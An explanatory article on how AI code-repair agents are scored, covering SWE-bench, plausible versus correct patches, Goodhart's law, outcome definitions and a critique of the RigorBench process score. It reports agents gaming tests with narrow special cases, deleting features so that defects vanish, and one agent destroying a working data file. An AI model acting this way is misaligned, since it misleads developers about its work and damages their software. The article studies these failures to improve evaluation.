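# When a score for repair agents does not measure whether the defect was fixed

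## How repair agents are scored and how a score parts from its goal

A repair agent is an AI system that finds and fixes defects in software or in a running service. Most current agents combine a large language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text and code to produce more of both) with tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. A user or developer reports a problem, and the agent works on a copy of the code and submits a patch, which is a list of lines to add, remove or change. People who build or buy these agents want to know how often the patch fixes the defect. To find out, they need a set of defects, a procedure for running the agent on them, and a rule for scoring each run. The score can rise even when the agent fixes no more defects than before, and how easily this happens depends largely on what evidence the rule uses.

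### From a defect report to a patch

In a made-up example, a function that counts the days from one date to a later one treats February as having 28 days every year. For 28 February to 1 March 2024, it returns 1 instead of 2 because it leaves out 29 February. A user reports the error and includes those two dates.

*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 133 studies, divides the work that follows into stages. The agent interprets the report, which may be vague or incomplete, and gathers context from the code, its documentation and its change history. It then narrows down the files, functions or lines that probably need to change, which is called localization. Next, it writes one or more candidate patches, validates them with tests, execution logs or a language model as judge, and picks one to submit. For the day counter, the agent might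 call the function with the reported dates, see it return 1, find the table of month lengths, edit it and call the function again.

Designers fix different amounts of this route in advance. Some set the steps and their order, others let the model choose each action after seeing the result of the last, and many mix the two. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, examined 80 approaches on two public rankings and found that no single architecture consistently performed best. If agents can produce good repairs by working in quite different ways, an evaluator who awards points for one particular way will mark down some agents that repair well.

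An evaluator can examine a repair agent's trajectory, its intermediate products, and the final state of the software. The trajectory is the full record of what the agent read, wrote, executed and saw during a run. Intermediate products are things the agent makes along the way, such as a plan, a diagnosis or its own tests. The final state is the software with the patch in place. A process score is a number computed from the trajectory or the intermediate products. An outcome check examines the final state, and someone or something other than the agent carries it out.

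A process score with no term for the repair itself can give full marks to an agent that never fixes the defect. For example, an agent may reproduce the day counter's failure, trace it to the month table, write a test that expects 2, watch that test fail, and stop. The diagnosis is right and the test is good, but the function still returns 1.

### The usual benchmark

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, set the pattern that many later benchmarks follow. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes that maintainers review before merging) from 12 popular Python projects. They selected the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each change, and kept the 2,294 tasks that installed and ran and in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

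In each SWE-bench task, the agent receives the text of an issue and a snapshot of the codebase from before the fix. The issue averages 195 words and the codebase 438,000 lines. The developers' own fix, called the gold patch, edits about 33 lines on average. The agent submits a patch, which the grader applies to the snapshot before running two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests check whether the defect was repaired, because they fail on the original code and pass once the gold patch is applied. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so they show whether the agent's patch broke something that already worked. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and the median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. The main score is the percentage of tasks "resolved", meaning that the patch applies cleanly and all of these tests pass.

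The official protocol gives no partial credit. As *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes it, a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a run that yields no valid patch all count equally as failures. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) formulates its tasks the same way, and *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports its Python and Java results under the same rule.

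OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent does not see the tests. Martinez and Franch contrast this with Defects4J, an older set of Java bugs that comes with tests exposing each bug. They consider the SWE-bench arrangement closer to the position of a developer who has a new bug report but no test for it. Hiding the tests also makes it harder for an agent to write code that satisfies a test and does nothing more. However, issue texts often contain an example of the failure, and the developers may have built their test from the same example, so an agent may still be able to fit its code to the test.

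### Plausible and correct patches

Suppose this happened with the day counter. The hidden fail-to-pass test repeats the reported dates in 2024, and a pass-to-pass test uses the same dates in 2023, when the right answer is 1. One agent adds a special case that gives February 29 days if the year is 2024. Another implements the calendar's rule, which makes every year divisible by 4 a leap year except century years not divisible by 400. The table gives the number of days each version returns for 28 February to 1 March.

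| What the agent did | 2023 | 2024 | 2028 | Hidden tests | Defect fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced, located and tested the failure, left the function alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | fail | no |
| Added a special case for 2024 | 1 | 2 | 1 | pass | no |
| Implemented the leap-year rule | 1 | 2 | 2 | pass | yes |

The benchmark detects when an agent has changed nothing, but it cannot distinguish a patch that handles one leap year as a special case from a patch that implements the general rule, because no hidden test uses another leap year.

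Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the grader's tests, whether or not it is correct. A correct patch removes the defect as the requirement intends and preserves other wanted behaviour. The special case for 2024 and the leap-year rule are both plausible, but only the leap-year rule is correct. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) applied the distinction to repair programs that predate language models, and defined a plausible patch as one that produces correct output for every input in the validation test suite.

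The same pattern occurs in real projects, where it is less obvious. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a defect in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Creating a point with evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even though both coordinates were integers. The check used a function that extracts the imaginary part, and this function returned a value that Python treats as true whatever the input. The developers changed the check so that it tests whether the imaginary part is zero. The repair agent CodeStory made the check run only when evaluation is on. That stops the crash and passes the benchmark's tests, but a point with an imaginary coordinate is now also accepted when evaluation is off. Wang and colleagues exposed the difference with a test that creates such a point, for which only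 the developers' version raises the error.

Showing that the SymPy patch was wrong required comparing it with the gold patch and reading two helper functions. The leap-day example is easier to judge only because everyone knows the calendar.

### Goodhart's law

A weak test does limited harm unless someone acts on its result. Developers act on benchmark scores when they choose between versions of an agent, train the next one and advertise it. Goodhart's law is the usual name for what can then go wrong.

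The Reserve Bank of Australia traces Goodhart's law to a paper on British monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart gave at its Sydney conference in July 1975. Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks trying to hold down inflation had each tended to choose, as an intermediate target, the measure of the money supply that had so far moved most steadily with incomes. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), an unsigned post that reads as Goodhart's own recollection, recounts that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. It also calls the law a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. The original remark is therefore a warning from experience and does not predict how fast or how far a measure will fail.

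Most people now quote the blunter wording from Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That paper is about the audit of British universities, and FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* links the sentence to examination results.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a more precise definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. For repair agents, the goal, or target outcome, is to remove the defect without losing any wanted behavior. The proxy is whatever the evaluator measures instead. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause this effect.

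In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise that raises it. This affects every inexact measure. For example, a developer who tries fifty versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best pass rate is selecting partly for wrong patches that happened to pass the tests.

The extremal variant occurs when selection pushes the score to values where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Runs with four self-written tests may end in a repair more often than runs with one, but in the run with three hundred, the agent spent its whole budget on tests and never edited the function. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

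In the causal variant, intervening to raise the score weakens its correlation with the goal. A clear bug report makes a defect easier to reproduce and to repair, so reproductions and repairs tend to occur together. A developer who forces every run to include a reproduction may get more reproductions but no more repairs.

The adversarial variant requires another party with its own goals. An agent that was rewarded in training for passing tests adds the special case for 2024 because that is the shortest way to pass them.

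Selecting a winner from a ranking is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects, even if nobody cheats.

How much damage follows is a separate matter, and here Strathern's sentence claims too much. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy, and ask what happens to G as one demands ever higher values of M. Suppose that G and ξ both follow normal distributions with mean zero and variances a and b, that their covariance is c, and that a is larger than b. For a high threshold m, the expected goal among cases with M above m is then approximately

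(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

With a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0, the factor is three quarters, so each additional point of proxy still brings three quarters of a point of goal, but the correlation between M and G among those high-scoring cases shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case. Here, the scores in a ranking of repair agents can rise with real progress, while the ranking can still be a poor guide to which of the top two agents fixes more defects.

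In their strong case, which is much worse, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning very large values are not especially rare, and large discrepancies tend to come with low values of the goal. Pushing the proxy up then drives the goal to its minimum. A rule that gives one point for every test the agent writes, with no maximum, can lead to this sort of discrepancy. A percentage of resolved tasks has an upper limit, so for an ordinary benchmark these limiting results show only the general shape of the problem.

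### Gaps that need no gaming

A score can also be wrong when nobody is trying to raise it. OpenAI gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the issue text never mentions. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails on the import, so its score is too low. The SymPy patch may be an unintended error in the other direction, where the score is too high. CodeStory could have misread the cause of the crash in good faith, but we can't tell from the patch alone.

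The distinction makes no difference to the score on the day of the evaluation, but it starts to matter once somebody uses the score. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 runs. In 60 of them the agent wrote a test that reproduces the failure, and 45 of those ended in a correct patch. Of the other 40 runs, 10 did. A self-written test is then a decent but imperfect sign of a repair, since the success rate is 75 percent with one and 25 percent without, and nobody has distorted that relationship.

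Now the developer rewards the agent for writing such tests, and 95 of the next 100 runs include one. The process score rises from 60 to 95, but if the agent's ability to repair has not changed, 55 runs still end in a correct patch. At most 55 of the 95 runs with a test, or 58 percent, then contain a repair. An evaluator who trusted the old rate of 75 percent would expect about 71 of those runs to contain one.

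An evaluator can estimate an honest gap by having people inspect a sample of patches, and the estimate stays usable as long as the agents and the defects remain similar. Optimizing for the score changes the agents, so the sample has to come from runs made after the developer began optimizing, and the evaluator has to draw a new one whenever the optimization changes.

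## Deciding what counts as a fixed defect

Before counting fixed defects, an evaluator has to say what "fixed" means. For a repair agent's patch, the word covers five claims that someone can check separately:

- The reported failure no longer occurs.
- The patch removes the cause, so the same mistake does not produce other failures.
- The function that contained the defect still exists and does what its users want.
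- Nothing else broke.
- The repair lasts, for example through the next build or release.

A patch can meet any four of these and miss the fifth. Suppose an invoicing module reads the same month table as the day counter and needs February to have 28 days because the company bills in fixed periods. The table shows how five possible patches for the leap-day defect would do.

| Patch | Failure gone | Cause gone | Function still there | Nothing else broke | Lasts |
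|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a special case for 2024 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Deletes the day counter and the button that calls it | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Puts the leap-year rule into the shared month table | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Puts the rule into a file that the next build overwrites | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Puts the rule into the day counter's own source code | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

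An evaluator who checks only that the program has stopped returning 1 for the reported dates would accept all five.

In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) measured how often a patch stops the failure but leaves the cause. They ran two agents, their own Kumushi and OpenAI's Codex, on 178 security flaws in C and C++ programs. Together, the agents produced 305 patches that stopped the reported crash, passed the developers' tests and survived twelve hours of fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly alters the crashing input to find others that still cause a crash. Three raters examined each patch and judged, by majority vote, that 57 (19 percent) only suppressed the symptom. The raters were graduate students in software security, not the programs' maintainers, so these labels are informed opinions.

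A patch may also do what the issue asks but remove other behavior that should have stayed. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) describes such a patch for Django, a Python web framework. The issue asked that a default sort order stop affecting how the database groups rows. The patch stopped every sort order from affecting the grouping, including those the programmer explicitly requests. The fail-to-pass test uses only the default order, and the pass-to-pass tests did not catch the loss.

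Whether a change lasts is easier to see in a project's history than in a benchmark run. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged pull requests by coding agents, mostly from the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 22.9 percent were followed by a fix that edited at least one of the same files. People labeled a sample of these pairs of pull requests and fixes, and a language model labeled the rest, to identify fixes that corrected a problem the earlier change had introduced. Such fixes followed 4.5 percent of the agents' pull requests, and the odds of one were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same repositories. The pull requests included changes of every kind, not only repairs, and the method misses any defect that nobody noticed within a month.

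### Repaired, removed or still there

Deleting code is often the quickest way to get rid of a defect in it. Early repair programs sometimes passed their tests by deleting functions, and *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often current agents do something similar.

Wynter prepared 30 pull requests for ten open-source projects, each adding a small feature, and planted 31 defects in 25 of them. Most of these defects break a project rule that isn't evident from the code. For example, a module in the data layer imports a web route, or a new command lacks a required test. The coding agent Claude Code worked on each pull request five times per configuration, using a small, a medium and a large model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1), which gives 125 runs per configuration on the defective pull requests.

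When the agent worked alone, it had to review the change and fix any problems. In the other configurations, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch. If findings remained, the agent got another attempt. CodeAssure also has a deletion check, which reports when the agent has removed a file that the pull request added. Wynter ran the experiment with this check on and off.

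A separate scoring program sorted the runs into three outcomes:

- **Repaired:** every planted defect is gone, and every non-test file that the pull request added still exists and contains code.
- **Feature removed:** every planted defect is gone, but so is at least one of those files, or its contents. Undoing a rename counts too if the rename was the feature.
- **Not repaired:** at least one planted defect remains, whatever else the agent did.

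The repair rate counts only repaired runs, while the defect-gone rate also counts runs where the agent removed the feature. Wynter later built the repaired versions and inspected the changes. This gives a stricter rate that counts only repairs that compile and keep their feature.

| Model and help | Defect gone | Repaired | Repaired, compiles, keeps feature | Runs with feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
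| Haiku, alone | 38% | 28% | 26% | 13 |
| Haiku, findings, deletion check off | 86% | 71% | 54% | 19 |
| Haiku, findings, deletion check on | 91% | 86% | 69% | 7 |
| Sonnet, alone | 72% | 47% | 46% | 31 |
| Sonnet, findings, deletion check off | 97% | 74% | 70% | 29 |
| Sonnet, findings, deletion check on | 96% | 94% | 90% | 2 |
| Fable, alone | 80% | 45% | 45% | 44 |
| Fable, findings, deletion check off | 100% | 86% | 85% | 17 |
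| Fable, findings, deletion check on | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0 |

On its own, Fable got rid of the defects in 80 percent of runs but repaired them in 45 percent. Ranking by the defect-gone rate would put Fable above Sonnet, although the two repaired defects about equally often. Findings raised the strictest rate by 43 to 48 percentage points. The deletion check turned many removals into repairs, but the check's effect on Fable's repair rate comes from a few pull requests and is not statistically significant.

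Wynter found gaps in this definition after looking at scored runs and added the rules about emptied files and undone renames, which moved nine runs from "repaired" to "feature removed". The build and feature check covered 851 runs scored as repaired, including some from a side comparison with GitHub Copilot's code review, and 75 failed. Fifty did not compile, four were stubs, and 21 kept the new file but deleted the behavior it was meant to add.

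On the five pull requests without a defect, agents working alone edited the code in 61 of 75 runs and deleted the feature in another 5. With CodeAssure, which reported no defects, they changed nothing. An evaluation that contains only defective code would miss this kind of damage to defect-free code.

The size of the gain from findings is open to doubt because Wynter is affiliated with the company that makes CodeAssure, the planted defects broke rules the checker already included, and the agents with findings had different instructions as well as the extra attempt. Nobody ran the projects' tests, so a repair that compiles may still be wrong. But the gap between the defect-gone rate and the repair rate also appears in runs without the checker, so it does not depend on how good CodeAssure is.

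### Partial measures for defects in several places

Some defects need coordinated changes in several places, and an agent may complete only part of the repair. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 404 such bugs and assessed the patches at successive levels. A fault counts as located if the patch edits every file that the developers edited. The next measures are whether the patch compiles and how much it reduces the number of failing tests. At the highest level, the patch counts as a repair if no test fails.

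| Agent | Fault located | Compiles | Mean drop in failing tests | All tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 66% | 100% | 2.17 | 93% |
| Codex | 75% | 99% | 2.16 | 87% |
| Gemini-cli | 49% | 94% | −2.10 | 43% |
| Qwen Code | 40% | 97% | −1.50 | 27% |

An agent can pass all the tests for a bug without locating the fault. Claude Code located 267 faults but passed all tests on 375 bugs, so at least 108 of its passing patches did not touch every file that the developers had changed. Some of these patches may be good repairs that differ from the developers' fix, while others may have left a fault that no test covers.

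An agent can locate a fault without fixing it correctly. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 tasks that no agent had solved and that had short gold patches. The best agents found the right file in all 12, but in 10 they made the change at the wrong level or with the wrong scope. In Matplotlib, a plotting library, saving and reloading a figure doubled its resolution. The agent corrected the scaling in four display files, whereas the developers changed three lines in the code that saves the figure.

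Compiling is even weaker evidence that a patch fixed the defect, since 97 percent of Qwen Code's patches compiled but only 27 percent passed the tests. The drop in failing tests is a net figure, so a patch that repairs three tests and breaks one scores the same as a patch that repairs two and breaks none. The average drop also depends heavily on rare, very bad patches. One Gemini-cli patch raised the number of failing tests by 488.

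A patch that passes all tests is plausible but may still be wrong. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) compared 50 test-passing patches from one agent with the developers' patches, and 43 of them behaved the same as the developers'. In a case from *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a patch removed many instances of a defect but left five in one part of the code, yet it passed the original tests.

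### Failure, damage and justified refusal

Net scores cause another problem when an agent has a good reason not to repair something. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) had agents maintain a TypeScript copy of a Python program that they could read but not run. A new version of the Python program arrived with about eighteen changed values, one logic change and three definitions deliberately left out. The agents had to update the copy as far as they could justify and mark each of its 96 behaviors as unaffected, affected or unprovable. Then 576 hidden checks tested the copy.

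The net repair score was the gain in passing checks divided by the largest possible gain. An agent that found a definition missing could decline to return any result that depended on it. Checks that had passed with the old value then failed, which lowered the score. In an invented example, 520 checks pass at the start and 565 could pass. One agent repairs 20 checks and declines to answer 18 that had passed, because the data for them is missing. Another repairs 30 and breaks 28, and a third repairs 2 and stops. All three have a net gain of 2 out of a possible 45, or about 4 percent.

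Hsu and colleagues then counted repairs, damage and refusals separately. Only one of the 42 sessions had damaged working behavior, and every other apparent loss was a refusal. In that session, the agent correctly identified every changed behavior but then regenerated the data file, after which the copy passed 0 checks, down from 520. The smaller model's median repair rate, however, was 10 percent under its best condition, lower than the net score had suggested. Hsu and colleagues chose this breakdown after seeing the results and ran each condition once per test program, so the individual rates are rough.

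A refusal should get its own label only if the evaluator knows that the agent lacked something it needed. Otherwise, an agent could refuse every hard task and never record a failure. Hsu and colleagues knew that something was missing because they had removed the definitions themselves. When agents cannot verify a result, they also need a way to report this without disabling code that may still work.

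### Whose verdict counts

Most defects have no outside reference, such as a calendar, that settles the correct behavior, so the evaluator has to choose an authority. One option is the issue text, which the agent has read but which is often incomplete. *TestJack* (2026) classified 29 of 113 tasks in the benchmark DeepSWE as underspecified, meaning that the prompt omits a requirement and most of the models that ever pass the task skip it. In one task, a program had to report a recovery after consecutive successful checks. The reference program resets its counter before it reports, so it gives the number of successes as 0. All seven audited runs reported 2, the length of the completed streak, and failed.

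Part of the gold patch's precision comes from choices that nobody asked for. Gerek and colleagues describe a Django issue about a crash on an out-of-range year. Thirteen of 15 submitted patches extended the existing error handler, which returns a fallback string for malformed dates. The gold patch instead returns "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. All 15 submissions failed because the test requires that exact string.

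Gold patches may also repair more than the report describes. *CodeMechanic* (2026) audited 51 of its own plausible patches and found 34 acceptable for the reported failure, but only 17 equivalent to the developers' broader repair. The success rate for these patches is therefore 67 percent if judged by the report and 33 percent if judged by the developers' repair. Other gold patches do too little, which is why Wang, Basque and colleagues used them only for reference. Comparing a patch with the gold patch also takes judgment. In *SiblingRepair* (2026), the assigned assessor was unsure about 222 of 1,751 plausible patches, and three people then settled those cases by discussion.

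A written specification could resolve such cases, but many projects have none. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of developers who assume, without writing it down, that a year field holds only positive numbers. Where a specification exists, a rule from *TestSuiteBench* (2026) is worth copying. A judge who blames either the test or the specification for a failure must quote the deciding sentence word for word, and the verdict is void if that sentence is not in the specification.

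Maintainers know what they wanted, but their decision to merge also reflects other concerns. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers rejected 46 percent of the fixes from four coding agents, sometimes because the issue had low priority. Outside reviewers are not a reliable substitute. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch, and all five agreed on 118 of them.

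The procedure in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) helps when these authorities disagree. The evaluator marks each requirement as settled by the specification, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For each open requirement, the evaluator tries to describe a reasonable, correct fix that would violate it. If such a fix exists, the gold patch's choice should not decide the verdict. In the Django case, the existing code had a fallback for malformed dates, which favors the patches that failed. If a maintainer can settle an open requirement, the evaluator should ask before the runs and add the answer to the task, because otherwise agents have to meet a requirement they never saw.

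Some cases remain undecided even then. Wang, Pradel and Liu, who exposed the faulty SymPy patch, inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the gold patch. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and were uncertain about 51. The share of incorrect patches is 85 percent if the uncertain cases are left out, 29 percent if they are counted as correct, and 95 percent if they are counted as incorrect. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping such cases visible. An evaluator can do this by recording "cannot be determined" as an outcome with a reason, including these cases in the total, and reporting the range of possible scores. A timeout or a broken test environment needs a different label, because another run may settle the case.

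### An outcome definition for the leap-day defect

For the day counter, the evaluator can write down each check and the authority for it before any agent runs. Each check counts the days from 28 February to 1 March unless the table gives other dates.

| Claim | Check | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failure gone | 2024 gives 2 | issue text |
| Cause gone | 2028 and 2000 give 2, and 2100 gives 1 | Gregorian calendar |
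| Function still there | existing callers can use it, and 1 January 2023 to 1 January 2024 gives 365 | existing code |
| Nothing else broke | 2023 gives 1, invoice totals stay the same, and all tests that passed before still pass | existing code and tests |
| Repair lasts | every check above passes again after a clean build | the project's build instructions |

The evaluator records all five results and then gives the run the first label that applies:

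1. **Feature removed:** the function is gone, or existing callers can no longer use it.
2. **Not repaired:** the reported dates still give a wrong number.
3. **Symptom only:** the reported dates give 2, but another year shows that the cause remains.
4. **Repaired with damage:** the leap-year rule works, but something else broke.
5. **Temporary:** the checks pass at first and fail after a clean build.
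6. **Cannot be determined:** no check has failed, but the authorities do not settle one of the claims. This would apply if a patch changed what the function returns when the second date is the earlier one, and nobody could say whether any caller needs the old result.
7. **Repaired:** all five claims hold.

Only the last label counts as a fixed defect. The definition also covers only dates from 1583 onward, the first full year of the Gregorian calendar, because the issue does not mention earlier years. For 1500, the Gregorian rule applied backwards gives 1, while the Julian calendar in use at the time gives 2. The evaluator accepts either answer, so that year does not affect the verdict.

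## Checking whether the score includes the repair

Once the evaluator has defined "fixed", the next step is to check whether the score depends on it. This takes only the scoring rule and some arithmetic, so it can come before the first run:

1. Write the score as a single formula, including weights, caps and the default values for terms that do not apply to a task.
2. For each term, list what the grader observes to compute it. Ask whether the value would have to change if the agent had fixed the defect and done everything else the same way.
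3. Suppose that the defect is still there, and give every term the highest value it can then have. The total is the highest score an agent can reach without a repair.

If that total is close to the highest score possible with a repair, a high score is no evidence that the agent fixed anything.

On SWE-bench, an agent that leaves the day counter alone fails the fail-to-pass test, so the highest score with the original code is 0. But the special case for 2024 gets full marks even though it also leaves the defect in place. Step 3 is therefore worth doing twice, once with the original code and once with a partial repair. The calculation with the original code shows whether the score includes the repair at all, and the one with a partial repair shows how precisely the tests measure it. An evaluator can make the measurement more precise by adding tests, but this does not help if the score has no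 term for the repair.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong because several common score terms seem to depend on the repair but do not. Whether the old tests still pass depends on how the program behaves, but the day counter's old tests passed with the defect in place. An agent can also earn credit for a correct diagnosis or a good test without making a repair, as in the earlier example of the agent that stopped before the fix.

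### RigorBench: seven terms and no repair

*RigorBench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) is a benchmark for "process discipline". The paper compares an agent that forms a hypothesis, makes a targeted fix and adds a regression test with one that tries five patches until the tests happen to pass. Most benchmarks give both the same score, although the second agent is more likely to leave hidden defects. RigorBench is meant to distinguish them. It has 100 tasks in five equal groups: feature requests, subtle bugs, tasks designed to make the first attempt fail, impossible or ambiguous requests, and multi-step refactorings.

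The main process measure, called RigorScore, is a weighted sum of seven terms, each between 0 and 1:

RigorScore = 0.15 PF + 0.15 VC + 0.20 RE + 0.10 AQ + 0.10 ATI + 0.20 TAD + 0.10 EE

The terms are as follows:

- Planning fidelity (PF) = 0.30 × whether a plan exists + 0.35 × how finely it divides the work + 0.35 × how well the order of the agent's steps matches the plan.
- Verification coverage (VC) = 0.35 × the share of implemented functions or features with a test + 0.30 × the code coverage that the agent's tests add + 0.35 × the share of requirements with a test.
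- Recovery efficiency (RE) = 0.30 / (1 + 0.2n) + 0.35 × the variety of strategies tried + 0.35 × (1 − the share of tokens spent on failed recoveries), where n is the number of times the agent had to recover from an error.
- Abstention quality (AQ) measures whether the agent declines or asks for clarification on impossible or ambiguous tasks. Every other task gets a default of 0.50.
- Atomic transition integrity (ATI) = 0.40 × the share of intermediate states that build + 0.40 × the share in which no previously passing test fails + 0.20 × the quality of the commits.
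- Test assertion density (TAD) = the average number of meaningful assertions per test function, divided by 5 and capped at 1.
- Exploration efficiency (EE) = files modified / (files read + files modified).

No term in the score requires the defect to be fixed. Verification coverage gives credit for tests whether or not they pass. Atomic transition integrity uses test results, but only from tests that passed earlier.

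Suppose an agent working on the day counter writes a detailed plan to read the source file, reword a comment and write tests, and follows it in order. Each test function has five meaningful assertions with the right expected values. The project builds after every step and the old tests still pass. The agent commits its work with a clear message and stops, but the function still returns 1 for the reported dates.

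A second agent repairs the function. It also plans well and tests every requirement, but it averages three assertions per test function. It reads five files, including the invoicing module that uses the same month table, and edits one. Its first two attempts fail and the third works. It uses 20 percent of its tokens on failed recoveries, and an old test fails in one of five intermediate states. The table shows the results of applying the published formulas to these invented figures.

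| Term | Weight | Comment edited, no repair | Defect repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning fidelity | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Verification coverage | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recovery efficiency | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Abstention quality | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Atomic transition integrity | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Test assertion density | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Exploration efficiency | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
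| **RigorScore** | | **0.90** | **0.75** |

The agent that repairs nothing scores higher partly because it never tries a fix, so it has no failed fix to recover from. The other agent loses points for opening the invoicing module, although opening it is how the agent would find out that changing the shared month table breaks the invoices.

The 0.90 depends on several assumptions. The formulas do not define strategy variety for a run without recoveries, and the calculation gives it full marks. Giving it zero lowers the score to 0.83. The calculation also gives full marks for added coverage, which is possible only if no earlier test covered the code. If the agent's tests add no coverage, the score falls by another 0.045, to about 0.79. The new plan and test files are not counted as modified files. Including them would raise exploration efficiency to 0.75 and the original total to about 0.93.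 The comment also affects the score, because exploration efficiency would be 0 if the agent had modified no file.

The highest average that Madiraju and Madiraju measured was 0.53, but that comes from real runs on all 100 tasks, including the impossible ones, so it isn't directly comparable with one imagined run on an easy defect. The formula's maximum on an ordinary task is more informative. It is 0.95, because abstention quality stays at 0.50, and an agent can get equally close to that maximum whether or not it repairs the defect.

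### What RigorBench does report about outcomes

Madiraju and Madiraju call process evaluation complementary to outcome benchmarks, and they do not offer RigorScore as a measure of repair. They report a separate outcome score based on test pass rates, feature completeness and the absence of regressions. Someone who reads both scores would notice that the first agent in the example had failed. The problem arises when someone ranks, selects or trains agents on RigorScore alone.

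The experiment compared four harnesses, meaning the instructions and tools around a language model, and ran all of them with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Harness | RigorScore | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Rigor | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Superpowers | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Agent-Skills | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Baseline | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Agent-Rigor's lead on both scores does not make RigorScore, the process score, a substitute for the outcome. Agent-Skills has the lowest process score but the second-highest outcome score. Across tasks within a single harness, the correlation between the two scores was 0.12 for Agent-Rigor and 0.05 for the baseline, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

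Madiraju and Madiraju also fitted a line through the four harnesses:

Outcome = 0.26 + 1.07 × RigorScore

The line predicts an outcome of 1.22 for the imagined run with a RigorScore of 0.90, which is above the maximum of 1. The line fits four averages between 0.39 and 0.53, so it can't be relied on for scores near the maximum, which an agent would reach under strong optimization.

Madiraju and Madiraju disclose that they developed Agent-Rigor and acknowledge that its high process score is partly built in, because the harness enforces the planning that the benchmark rewards. Planning alone accounts for about 0.09 of its 0.13 lead over the baseline. They also report two different averages for its exploration efficiency, 0.85 and 0.45. By the published formula, 0.85 corresponds to nearly six modified files for every file read, which is hard to believe for most tasks. Evaluators who adopt someone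 else's score should recompute a few of its terms from the raw logs before relying on the total.

Testing different weights would not have exposed the missing repair term. Madiraju and Madiraju based the weights on a survey of ten senior engineers, then varied each weight by up to 50 percent and found that the ranking of harnesses did not change. This is useful evidence that the ranking does not depend on the exact weights, but the repair has a weight of zero, which stays zero under any percentage change.

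The same paper suggests that developers could use process measures as training signals, and it describes plans for a public leaderboard. Both would reward agents for raising the process score, so it matters whether agents still fix the defect when the score doesn't include the repair.

### Why an omitted quantity tends to shrink

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of this problem. A person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that covers only J of them. For a repair agent, the attributes might be the quality of the diagnosis, the number of tests and the repair itself, and the objective might omit the repair.

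The model makes these assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous and increases strictly with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a lower limit, written b_k for attribute k.
- A continuous constraint limits which combinations are possible, and increasing any attribute uses up some of the available room.
- The machine's objective, the proxy, is continuous and increases strictly with every attribute it covers.
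- The machine changes the world step by step, always within the constraint, and pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower limit there (Theorem 1). If an omitted attribute were still above its limit, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed room to increase an attribute that the proxy covers. This would raise the proxy, so the optimization would not have ended.

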